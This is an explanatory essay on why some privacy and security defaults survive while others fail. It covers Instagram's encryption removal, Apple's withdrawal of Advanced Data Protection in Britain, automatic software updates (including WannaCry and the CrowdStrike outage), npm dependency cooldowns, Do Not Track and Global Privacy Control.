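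Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, but on Instagram it was only an option, available from 2023, that users had to turn on in each chat's privacy settings. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* reports that Meta offered it only in "some areas". In March 2026 Meta quietly edited a help page to say that the feature would end, according to MacRumors' *PSA* (2026), and on 8 May it removed the feature. Users could download their encrypted chats first. Meta did not explain what would happen to chats that nobody downloaded, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

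Instagram never had end-to-end encryption on by default, so Meta did not, strictly speaking, reverse a protective default. It abandoned its promise to make encryption the default and removed the option it had offered instead.

Meta said it removed encryption from Instagram because "very few people were opting in" and that anyone who wanted it could use WhatsApp. Platformer, the technology newsletter that received the statement, called it disingenuous. In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) of Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, argues that an opt-in feature available only in selected regions will have low use whatever people want. Research on defaults supports her argument, and Instagram's users also had to find the setting and turn it on again for every new chat.

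Low use under those conditions doesn't show that demand was high either. Many people may not care whether Meta can read their messages to friends. Meta could have found out by asking users a single yes-or-no question, or by making encryption the default in one country and counting how many people turned it off. Its statement includes no figures.

Meta's reason is stronger as an argument about cost. The Coalition, which wanted the decision reversed, concedes that running encrypted and unencrypted systems side by side creates engineering problems. A company that offers encryption as an option pays for much of the infrastructure a default would need, while only a few users benefit. The feature is unlikely to stay optional for long, because the company can save money by removing it or get more for its money by extending it to everyone. Meta made encryption the default on Messenger, where it had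 also begun as an option, and removed it from Instagram.

Outside pressure may explain why Meta treated the two apps differently. New Mexico was suing Meta for exposing children to harm, and the state's attorney general said the lawsuit had led to the removal, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG says Meta dropping Instagram encryption amid child-safety trial* (2026). The US Take It Down Act also required platforms, from 19 May 2026, to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Sifaoui notes the eleven-day gap between the removal and that date but says nobody has established whether Meta chose the timing deliberately.

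Neither explanation can be complete, since Meta faced the same law and the same lawsuit over Messenger. *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes how the state used Messenger's encryption as key evidence, but Meta kept that encryption. Legal pressure probably made Meta less willing to extend encryption to another service, and an option that few people used was the easiest to give up.

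Two weeks before Meta's announcement, TikTok said it would not introduce end-to-end encryption (Help Net Security, *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*). It encrypts messages on the way to its servers and in storage, but trained staff can read them for safety investigations and legal requests. A spokesperson told Fortune that this makes the platform "undesirable for those who would attempt to share illegal material" (Gioino 2026, *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*). TikTok presented the lack of end-to-end encryption as a safety feature, which would have been hard to do if users expected it on every service. Gioino reads the two companies' decisions as the end of unconditional privacy promises on social media. But three days after Instagram dropped its option, Apple and Google began encrypting texts between their phones by default, so the retreat from encryption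 did not extend to messaging in general.

### The case for letting the company read messages

Child-protection groups object to end-to-end encryption both as a default and as an option. Their case is strongest on a service like Instagram, where an adult can search public profiles for children, write to one and continue in private messages. A child may not recognise grooming, or may be too frightened to report it, so a system that relies on reports will miss abuse that an automatic scan could catch. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed Instagram's change and said encryption lets abusers "evade detection", according to MediaPost's *Instagram Ends End-To-End DM Encryption*.

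Some of the best evidence for this view comes from inside Meta. Documents from the New Mexico case, which Sifaoui summarises, include a projection that default encryption could cut Meta's abuse reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children by around 65%. Meta's head of content policy warned that Zuckerberg was making "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations" under encryption.

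Fewer reports don't necessarily mean more abuse. A report protects a child only if someone acts on it, and the projection doesn't include how many of the lost reports would have led to an arrest or a rescue. Still, it would be surprising if none of them mattered. Sifaoui replies that Meta's ability to see messages doesn't mean it will stop the harm in them. Companies can also protect children without reading messages, for example by preventing adults from contacting children they have no connection with, but such methods can't find a known abuse image that two adults exchange.

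Privacy also protects some victims. People who have suffered domestic violence often disclose it in direct messages, and an abuser might try to obtain those messages through a court. Safety Net's *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* advises survivors' advocates to stop treating Instagram messages as private. It also acknowledges that removing encryption may help Meta detect exploitation.

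Removing Instagram's encryption option probably brought children little direct benefit if Meta is right that very few people used it. The benefit would be larger if offenders were especially likely to turn encryption on, which is plausible, though no published figure shows it. The more important effect is that Meta no longer plans to encrypt everyone else's messages on Instagram, which has three billion users.

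Scanning for abuse is also partly voluntary. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to extend until August 2027 the temporary rules that let platforms choose to scan for child abuse material. A company that encrypts everything therefore gives up one voluntary protection to offer another, which protects different people.

### Apple's withdrawal in Britain

Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection in Britain began with a government order. The opt-in feature, introduced at the end of 2022, extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Without it, Apple keeps the keys to photos, notes and device backups in its own data centres and can hand over that data in response to a warrant.

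In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The order covered Apple's users worldwide, according to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The next month, after the Washington Post revealed the order, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. This removed the option of end-to-end encryption for ten categories of data, according to Apple's notice to British customers. Fifteen categories that Apple end-to-end encrypts by default, including saved passwords and health data, were unaffected, as were iMessage and FaceTime.

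Apple can't switch the feature off for existing users because it doesn't have their keys, so it said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. By 21 November 2026, 21 months later, it had set no deadline, and new British users still couldn't turn the feature on, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

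After protests from Washington, the government reportedly replaced the notice with one limited to British users. In October 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, dismissed Apple's first complaint because circumstances had changed. Apple then brought a second complaint, which the civil-liberties group Liberty (2026) disclosed in August. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the notice existed, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

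The government's statement after the ruling, reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), makes the police case well. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and the government sees no reason why online storage should be different. Apple had answered lawful requests for years, and the government says the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It adds that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". The last point is hard to dismiss, because a few firms' choices do determine what a warrant can reach.

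The comparison with a house search fails because a warrant covers one suspect's home, while withdrawing Advanced Data Protection made end-to-end encrypted backups unavailable to every new user in Britain. Apple now holds the keys to those users' backups, and the keys are worth stealing. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, makes a similar argument about secrecy. He told Martin that a notice that can remove an encryption service from millions of people is not like a live police operation and does not deserve the same protection from scrutiny.

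For the adoption condition, such an order is the reverse of a gatekeeper's penalty, because it makes keeping the protection worse for a company than dropping it. The New Mexico lawsuit has a similar effect because it relies on a company's decision to encrypt as evidence against that company. Apple's response limited the loss of protection to one country. If Apple had built the access that the original notice reportedly demanded, customers everywhere would have had weaker protection without being told.

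### Why WhatsApp kept its default

Several explanations fit WhatsApp's record on its own, but comparing WhatsApp with other services from the same two companies rules some of them out.

| Service | Encryption setting | Main source of income | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage | On for everyone since 2011 | Apple's device sales | Kept |
| WhatsApp | On for everyone since 2016 | Charges to businesses, and some advertising outside chats | Kept |
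| Messenger | On by default from December 2023 | Advertising | Kept |
| Instagram messages | Option for each chat, in some regions, from 2023 | Advertising | Removed in May 2026 |
| Advanced Data Protection | Option from the end of 2022 | Apple's device sales | Closed to new users in Britain |

How a service makes money doesn't explain whether it kept encryption. WhatsApp has less reason to read messages because it can sell everything it sells without seeing them, but Messenger and Instagram both depend on advertising, and only Instagram dropped encryption. Messages may also be becoming more valuable to companies that can read them. Sifaoui notes that in December 2025 Meta disclosed that people's use of its AI tools in private conversations could inform the advertising they see, and the editor of a rival encrypted service has asked whether Instagram messages might now help to train AI.

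WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users before it encrypted any message end to end, although the Coalition claims that the app exists "precisely because of" encryption. Encryption is now central to how Meta presents WhatsApp, but the app's reputation for it and users' expectations grew out of the default. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new privacy terms that did not change its encryption, and millions of people still installed Signal or Telegram within days. WhatsApp postponed the terms by three months. Removing encryption would presumably hurt it far more.

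Instagram's users had no such expectations, and Meta could point the few objectors to WhatsApp. For WhatsApp's users, Meta's only comparable alternative is Messenger. WhatsApp's default therefore made it easier for Meta to remove encryption from Instagram.

Messenger is hard to explain by reputation, since few people chose it for its privacy. Yet Meta kept its encryption even while facing a lawsuit that cited it. Meta had already rebuilt the service, and reversing course would have meant rebuilding it again and admitting to users that it could now read their chats. The default is only three years old, though, which is too short a time to draw firm conclusions.

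In all five cases, services that had encryption on by default kept it, and services that offered it as an option removed it in at least one place. Sifaoui concludes that a privacy feature is real if it is on by default and fragile if users must go looking for it. This rule predicts well which features survived here, but it is weaker as a claim about causes, because companies are more likely to make a protection the default when they already intend to keep it. Meta's failure to deliver the default it had promised for Instagram may have been an early sign that its commitment was weakening. The British case is also a poor test, because Apple removed the option there in response to a government order and still offers it elsewhere.

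Governments are now putting pressure on defaults too. After winning a verdict against Meta, New Mexico asked the court to order changes, including "protecting minors from encrypted communications". Schneier fears that Meta could end up having to make everyone's messages less secure. In Britain, WhatsApp asked to join Apple's first case, but the tribunal refused in July 2025. One question for the 2027 hearing is whether the government may use its powers to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If so, the government could more easily challenge services that encrypt by default, including WhatsApp.

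## Automatic updates: from optional downloads to silent patching

WhatsApp's encryption and Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites both reached users through an older protective default, software that downloads and installs its own updates. All large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an attacker take over the computer. The maker can often fix such a mistake within days of learning about it, but the fix, called a patch, protects only people who install it.

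### The gap between a fix and its installation

Releasing a patch can increase the danger for everyone who hasn't installed it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and work out how to break into computers that still run the old version.

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, divide the delay in updating a program into four steps: discovering that an update exists, downloading it, installing it and starting to run it. Users can hold up any step, and many did. After an earlier study, people wrote to the two researchers that they avoided updates because prompts appeared at bad moments, such as during a presentation, and because some updates broke things or changed an interface they liked. In July 2008 Google (2008) reported that 637 million people were using an outdated or unpatched browser.

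A silent update checks for, downloads and installs a new version without involving the user. In 2009 Google's Chrome checked for updates every five hours, even when the browser was closed, and installed them in the background. Users got the new version the next time they restarted the browser. Chrome was then the only popular browser whose users could not turn updates off.

Duebendorfer, who worked at Google, and Frei, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, used this difference to compare update methods. Browsers send their version number with each page request, so they could count versions in Google's server logs. They counted each browser once a day and followed every new release for 21 days. For each browser, the table gives the best result among its four latest releases, as a share of users of the same major version.

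| Browser | What the user had to do | On the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept a prompt, which restarted the browser | 85% |
| Safari | Start the update in Apple's system updater | 53% |
| Opera | Download and reinstall, with about ten decisions | 24% |

Three weeks after a release, 47% of Safari users were still exposed to flaws that Apple had already fixed, about 16 times the share among Chrome users. Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days, probably because its prompt pushed people to restart at once, while Chrome gave no sign that a new version was waiting.

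The researchers could not measure Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, because it didn't report its minor version. The groups of users they compared also differed. Chrome was only a few months old, so its early users were probably keener on new software than the average Safari user. Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raised the concern that a Google engineer was praising a Google product. A comparison within Safari avoids the last two problems. When Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system for Safari updates, the share of users on the newest version after three weeks fell from 53% to 33%. The users were much the same, so the new requirement probably caused most of the drop.

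### From a recommended setting to a compulsory one

Windows XP offered four settings for updates, from installing them all automatically to turning them off. With Service Pack 2, a free overhaul of XP in 2004, Microsoft began urging users to choose the automatic setting. Google's Chrome browser, released four years later, updated itself without offering a choice. In 2013 Apple let iPhones update their apps automatically, and WordPress, the free software behind millions of websites, began installing its own security fixes with version 3.7. WordPress limited this to small releases and let site owners decide when to install major ones, which were more likely to break something.

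Microsoft went further in July 2015 with Windows 10, which made updates mandatory for home users (Darrow, 2015, *Listen up*). Users of Windows 8.1 could delay or refuse individual updates. Under the Windows 10 licence, users agreed to receive updates "without any additional notice", according to BetaNews' *Microsoft imposes Windows 10 automatic updates, whether you like it or not*. CIO's *Windows 10 will force automatic updates for all Home users* guessed that Microsoft wanted to avoid another Windows XP, which millions of people kept using after it was out of date. The article also listed faulty updates that had drained batteries and stopped Microsoft's own tablets from starting.

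The backlash was partly about another Microsoft practice, pushing owners of older computers to move to Windows 10. By May 2016, people were calling its methods sneaky (Darrow, 2016, *‘Sneaky’ Microsoft Windows 10 Updates Raise Ruckus*). EFF found that some people had responded by giving up security updates altogether, and it asked Microsoft to separate security updates from upgrades to a new system.

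Microsoft moved towards that position in stages. From May 2019 it let users decide when to install feature updates, the large releases that change how Windows works, until their version neared the end of its support (Spear, 2019, *Windows Experience*). The previous two feature updates had gone badly, according to TechTarget's *MS Backs Off Forcing Updates* (2019). Security updates stayed compulsory, though users could postpone them for up to 35 days. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that users could renew the 35-day pause as often as they liked, and could always shut down without installing anything. According to Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026), the employee who announced this had read 7,621 comments about updates, and the main complaints were bad timing and lack of control. The unlimited pause reached ordinary Windows 11 users on 14 July, according to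 Endicott's *Windows 11 finally lets you pause updates forever (with a catch)* (2026).

Letting people pause Windows updates repeatedly protects them less than the rule Microsoft imposed in 2015, but probably not by much. Windows still installs updates by default, and anyone who wants to avoid them has to renew the pause every five weeks. If the 2015 rule drove some people to disable updates entirely, allowing pauses may even leave more computers patched. Microsoft has published no figures that would settle this.

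### What the maker gets out of it

Automatic updates spread without the long stalemate that held back HTTPS, largely because a software maker gains from them whatever its rivals do. Duebendorfer and Frei point out that when everyone runs the latest version, users stop reporting bugs that the maker has already fixed, and engineers can stop testing old versions against new devices. In the adoption condition, v is high from the start, so the first adopter needs neither a network effect nor a gatekeeper.

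Updating software also protects people other than its user, as antivirus software does. The two researchers mention a network of 1.9 million infected computers that criminals had assembled in about two months, mainly through web pages that attacked visitors' browsers. A browser maker that keeps every copy current to save on support also protects those criminals' other potential victims.

Duebendorfer and Frei concede that silent updating "takes control away from the user and gives it to the software vendor", though they expected most people to accept this, as people already accepted websites that change overnight. But the channel that delivers a security fix can also deliver a redesign, an advertisement or the removal of a feature. A company that uses it for those things makes people want to turn off updates, and they can't refuse the redesigns without also refusing the fixes. The users who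 avoided Windows updates in 2016 were reacting to that bundling more than to the patches.

### Where patches were slow to arrive

Android phones didn't fit this pattern because no single company controlled the whole update route. Google writes Android, but a fix then had to pass through the chip maker and the phone's manufacturer, and often through a mobile carrier that wanted to test it. Each bore a cost for a phone it had already sold. Google eventually moved parts of Android into components it could update directly through its own app store, which made the route more like Chrome's.

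On company servers, the obstacle to automatic updates was the fear that they would break something. An administrator is blamed at once if an update stops the payroll system, but nobody notices when an update prevents an attack. Companies therefore test patches before installing them, and many asked for a predictable timetable. Microsoft has released most security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month since October 2003. Duebendorfer and Frei objected that a fixed timetable makes ordinary users wait for the convenience of large organisations, which are usually better defended.

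The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed the danger of delaying updates. On 14 March Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017). On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the tool to spread from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted each computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a researcher stopped it that evening by triggering a switch in its code.

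England's National Health Service was among the worst affected by WannaCry. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 were not infected, but many had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

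Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available, although early commentary blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Windows 7 was also the most common system in wider counts. Neowin's *New report indicates almost all WannaCry victims were on Windows 7* reported that Kaspersky, a security company, found it on 98% of the infected computers it saw. That count covered only Kaspersky's customers, and Ars Technica cites a figure of 67% from another firm, BitSight. XP computers tended to crash before WannaCry could infect them.

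NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking NHS trusts to install the patch, but it could not make them do so or tell whether they had. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The auditors found no clear link between infection and how well inspectors thought a trust was led, but infected trusts tended to be large, with more computers and more versions of Windows to look after.

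Automatic installation would have protected the ordinary Windows 7 desktops, but not some of the medical equipment, such as MRI scanners with Windows XP built in. Only the manufacturers could update those scanners, and their support was often poor. The trusts could have isolated those machines from the rest of the network, though this would have taken some manual work. Any trust could also have kept the attack out by configuring its firewall properly, whether or not it had patched.

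An unlimited pause could have left computers exposed to the same attack. Under a 35-day limit, a computer whose owner paused updates on 14 March would have had to install the fix by 18 April, 24 days before the attack. If the owner had been allowed to renew the pause once, the computer could have stayed vulnerable until 23 May.

### When the updater does the damage

Automatic updates let a company break millions of computers as quickly as it can repair them. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which large organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection rules that caused such crashes. It withdrew them 78 minutes later, but computers that had already crashed couldn't simply download the correction.

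Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and government agencies. The faulty security update disabled about forty times as many computers as WannaCry infected, although it did not encrypt files for ransom as WannaCry did.

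CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a simple mismatch. The new type of rule required 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Tests had missed this because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st place. The first rule that required a specific value there made the software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

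CrowdStrike already knew how to limit the damage from a faulty update. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. Google had staggered Chrome updates since at least 2009, when its servers offered each update to only some browsers at a time. An administrator quoted in Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* said his company did not let even Microsoft push updates to its computers unchecked.

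After the failure, CrowdStrike extended staged release to its detection rules. Each rule now goes to a small group of computers, then to successively larger groups, with a pause at each stage to check for crashes. Customers can also choose when and where to accept it. If the faulty rule had gone first to 1% of the computers it hit, it would have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. However, the last group waits longer for protection against a new attack.

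Other security companies had reason to copy this, and Microsoft gave them another. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), companies in its partner programme for security software must release updates gradually and monitor the results. David Weston, then a vice president for Windows security, told CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that falls short "can't be a partner" and loses access to Microsoft's systems. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, he said Microsoft had moved dozens of vendors to staged releases and others were still working on it. Microsoft is acting as a gatekeeper here, and because it also sells security software, it is setting conditions for its competitors.

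### Waiting as the protective choice

A new release can be dangerous for programmers because somebody may have tampered with it. Most modern software includes hundreds of packages, pieces of free code that other people publish in online registries. The largest registry for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, is npm. An attacker who steals one package author's password can publish a malicious version, and tools that always fetch the latest release will spread it within minutes.

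In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The malicious versions altered cryptocurrency addresses so that payments went to the attacker. npm removed them after roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* catalogues another wave of attacks from March to June 2026. The targets included Axios, a package for fetching data from the web, whose malicious versions went undiscovered for about three hours (Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*).

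A programmer who waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided both attacks. Several tools now wait by default, though by no means all:

| Tool | Waiting period | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | 24 hours | On since version 11 |
| Renovate, in its recommended settings | 3 days | On for npm packages |
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security fixes | On |
| npm's own installer | Set by the user, from February 2026 | Off |

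The dates and settings for pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, come from mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, describes the settings for Renovate, which, like GitHub's Dependabot, automatically proposes updates to programmers. Robert argues that a waiting period that is off by default might as well not exist for most projects. npm did plan to change a different default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that packages would need the programmer's permission to run their own code during installation.

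Critics quoted by Socket call the delay security theatre, because a patient attacker can plant code that stays dormant until the waiting period ends. GitHub accepts that waiting does little against such attacks and recommends it as one defence among several. Another worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will notice the malicious code. In the adoption condition, n(x) would then be negative, because each additional firm that waits would make waiting less useful to the rest. But discovery doesn't depend only on victims, since security companies also scan new packages as they appear, so much of the benefit should survive even if every firm waits.

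Whether to wait before installing a release depends on what it contains. As an invented example, if one release in 100,000 is poisoned and npm removes 90% of those within a day, waiting a day lowers the chance of installing a poisoned release by 0.9 in 100,000. If the release also fixes a flaw that attackers exploit on one unpatched system in 10,000 each day, waiting adds a risk of 10 in 100,000, about eleven times the risk it removes. For a release that fixes no security flaw, waiting only delays new features. Dependabot's exception for security fixes follows this reasoning.

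### The law catches up

The European Union (2024) made the practice a legal duty in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Where automatic security updates are applicable, manufacturers must turn them on by default, give users a clear and easy way to opt out, tell them when updates are available and let them postpone installation temporarily. Windows now offers something close to this, whereas its compulsory updates of 2015 would have fitted the Act's wording badly. Microsoft attributes the new pauses to user complaints, not the Act.

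The duty does not apply yet. The Cyber Resilience Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to TechTarget, more than 20 years after Microsoft started urging XP users to accept automatic updates. Since 11 September 2026, though, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a full notification within 72 hours (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). This rule also covers products that were on the market before that date (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026).

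The Act may change most where voluntary practice was weakest. A phone maker gained little from patching a model it no longer sold, but from December 2027 it will generally have to support new products for at least five years. According to Pinsent Masons, Commission guidance calls that "a floor, not a default", so products that people can expect to use for longer should get longer support. Sorena notes that the duty to update automatically doesn't extend to components, or to some professional and industrial products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates. Administrators of servers and factory equipment will still decide when to install a patch, as the NHS trusts did in 2017.

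## Do Not Track: a privacy setting that websites ignored

Do Not Track, a browser setting from the same period, worked only if the companies whose behaviour it tried to change cooperated, whereas a software maker can patch a user's computer without asking any other company.

A web page usually combines material from several companies. A news article may come from the newspaper's server while the advertisements around it come from an advertising company's. When the browser loads those advertisements, the advertising company can give it a cookie, a short piece of text with an identifying number, which the browser returns whenever it loads anything else from that company. This is called a third-party cookie because it comes from neither the user nor the site in the address bar. A company with advertisements on 10,000 sites can use these cookies to list which of those sites a given browser visited.

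### A request that sites could refuse

When Do Not Track was switched on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, including those to newspapers and advertising companies. The setting changed nothing else, so the browser still loaded advertisements and returned cookies.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, wrote the specification. Its final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), contains no rule about what a site must do when it receives the signal. A site could reply with a code, such as "N" for not tracking, but the browser couldn't check whether that was true. California law required sites only to disclose whether they complied, according to Hausladen, Wang and colleagues in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. A site could do that by announcing that it ignored the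 signal. Websites now ask AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy web pages, to stay away, and those requests also depend on the recipient to comply.

### From proposal to closure

In 2007 consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to publish a list of the domains that advertisers used for tracking, so that browsers could block them. In July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that instead sent websites a request not to track the user, a weaker protection because websites could ignore it. The FTC called for a Do Not Track system in December 2010, and Mozilla added the setting to Firefox in March 2011. By the end of 2012 every major browser had it. By then the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups, had told the US government that it would honour such a signal as long as browsers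 didn't turn it on by default.

In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track by default. People who accepted the "Express" settings when installing Windows 8 sent the signal without having asked to. Advertisers refused to honour it. In September Roy Fielding, an Adobe engineer and one of the specification's editors, added code to Apache, a widely used web server, to discard the signal if it came from Internet Explorer 10. The Apache project disabled his code a month later, but in April 2015 Microsoft gave way and said that Windows 10 would leave the setting off.

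W3C closed its Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019) told W3C's members that the reason was that "adoption has not proceeded". A few months earlier, participants had proposed a closing statement that blamed W3C's members for not implementing the standard. Wendy Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, thought too few websites had been willing to adopt the standard. The published text mentions browsers, third parties and "the ecosystem at large".

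Apple removed the setting from Safari within weeks because trackers could use it to recognise people. A company that can't use cookies can often identify a browser by its combination of fonts, screen size and settings, which is called fingerprinting. If one browser in 20 sends "DNT: 1", a tracker that receives it can rule out the other 19. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in February 2025.

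### How the default became an excuse

Do Not Track was an unusual default because it only told other companies what a user wanted, and a setting the user didn't choose is weak evidence of that. W3C's text warns that turning the signal on for everyone would make it "meaningless", and says that recipients must believe a user set it deliberately.

But leaving a default unchanged doesn't reveal a preference either way. A Firefox user who never opened the settings had not agreed to tracking, just as an Internet Explorer user who kept the default had not refused it. Yet advertisers tracked the Firefox user and disregarded the Internet Explorer user's signal. The W3C's text permitted the tracking because it let sites interpret a missing signal as they saw fit, within the law.

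The cost of honouring the signal also depended on how many people sent it. Suppose an advertising company loses 40% of its income from each user it can't track. If 5% of users turn the signal on, the company loses 2% of its income. If a default makes 80% of users send it, the company loses 32%. The advertisers' promise to respect a deliberate choice would cost them little while few people were likely to make that choice.

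Advertisers probably would not have kept their promise in any form that reduced tracking much, even if Microsoft had left the setting off. They could have ignored the signal from Internet Explorer 10 and still honoured it from Firefox, where users had to turn it on. Fielding's code showed how easy it was to separate the two. Yet very few companies honoured the signal from any browser, and nearly four years after Microsoft backed down, W3C still found too little adoption to continue the work. Google offered the setting in Chrome, off by default, but did not respond to the signal on its own sites.

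The adoption condition failed with or without Microsoft, because v was negligible, g was zero and c was a direct loss of revenue, which would have been larger for a company whose competitors kept tracking. The best counterargument is that nobody had settled what honouring the signal meant. The W3C left that to a separate document, which was still a draft in 2019, so a willing company would have had to guess whether it could go on counting visitors or detecting fraud. Microsoft's move may also have permanently damaged the negotiations. Still, an industry that wanted to keep its promise could have written its own definition and applied it to Firefox users.

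### Protections that browsers enforce themselves

A browser can also refuse to send third-party cookies. This works whether or not advertisers believe the user chose it, so browsers can turn it on by default. Safari began restricting third-party cookies in 2017 and has blocked them all by default since March 2020. Firefox has blocked cookies from known trackers by default since September 2019.

Apple extended the approach to phones in April 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the iPhone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. No similar estimate exists for Do Not Track, because almost no company lost anything by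 ignoring it.

Blocking third-party cookies also has limits, because advertisers' code can store a cookie in the name of the site the person is visiting. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) examined thousands of popular sites from computers in California. The median site that used OneTrust, a supplier of consent pop-ups, had eight such cookies.

Google, which earns most of its income from advertising, announced in January 2020 that Chrome would drop third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change three times. In July 2024 it said it would instead let users choose whether to allow the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt for that choice.

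Revenue explains these decisions well. Apple earns most of its money from devices and sells advertising mostly in its own App Store, where it needs no data from other companies. Mozilla gets most of its income from search engines, which can sell ads based on what someone has just typed. Google sells advertising on other companies' sites, where cookies that follow people between sites are valuable. It had pushed websites hard to adopt HTTPS, which does not stop that tracking. A gatekeeper can effectively enforce one protection and obstruct another, depending on how each affects its income.

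Google also had to satisfy Britain's competition authority, which worried that removing third-party cookies would hurt rival advertising companies more than Google, because Google learns plenty from its own search engine and video site. In 2022 the authority obtained binding commitments about how Google would proceed, and its involvement may account for much of the delay. But the competition concern arose only because one company owned both the browser and a huge advertising business.

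### The same signal with a law behind it

In 2020 Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed Global Privacy Control (GPC). *Technical Report* (2025) lists Mozilla, the New York Times and EFF among its backers. With GPC, the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request, a method technically almost identical to Do Not Track's.

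Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control (GPC) invokes an existing legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents forbid businesses to sell their personal information or share it for advertising. The law applies only to businesses above certain sizes, such as those with at least $25 million in annual revenue. It also requires less of sites than Do Not Track's supporters wanted, since a site may still record what visitors do on its own pages. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research, California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring GPC breaks the law. By August 2026 at least five states required businesses to honour the signal (W3C, *WG New Spec*, 2026).

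California also dealt with the objection that had defeated Microsoft's default. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires a business to treat the signal as a valid refusal if the browser's maker has made its effect clear in the settings or in public statements. This makes it hard for a business to argue that a particular visitor didn't mean to refuse.

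Researchers measure compliance by visiting sites with GPC on and reading the short code that many sites use to tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out. A site passes if its code changes to "opted out".

| Study | Date of test | Sites tested | Registered the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* | August 2022 | 464 | 12% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
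| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
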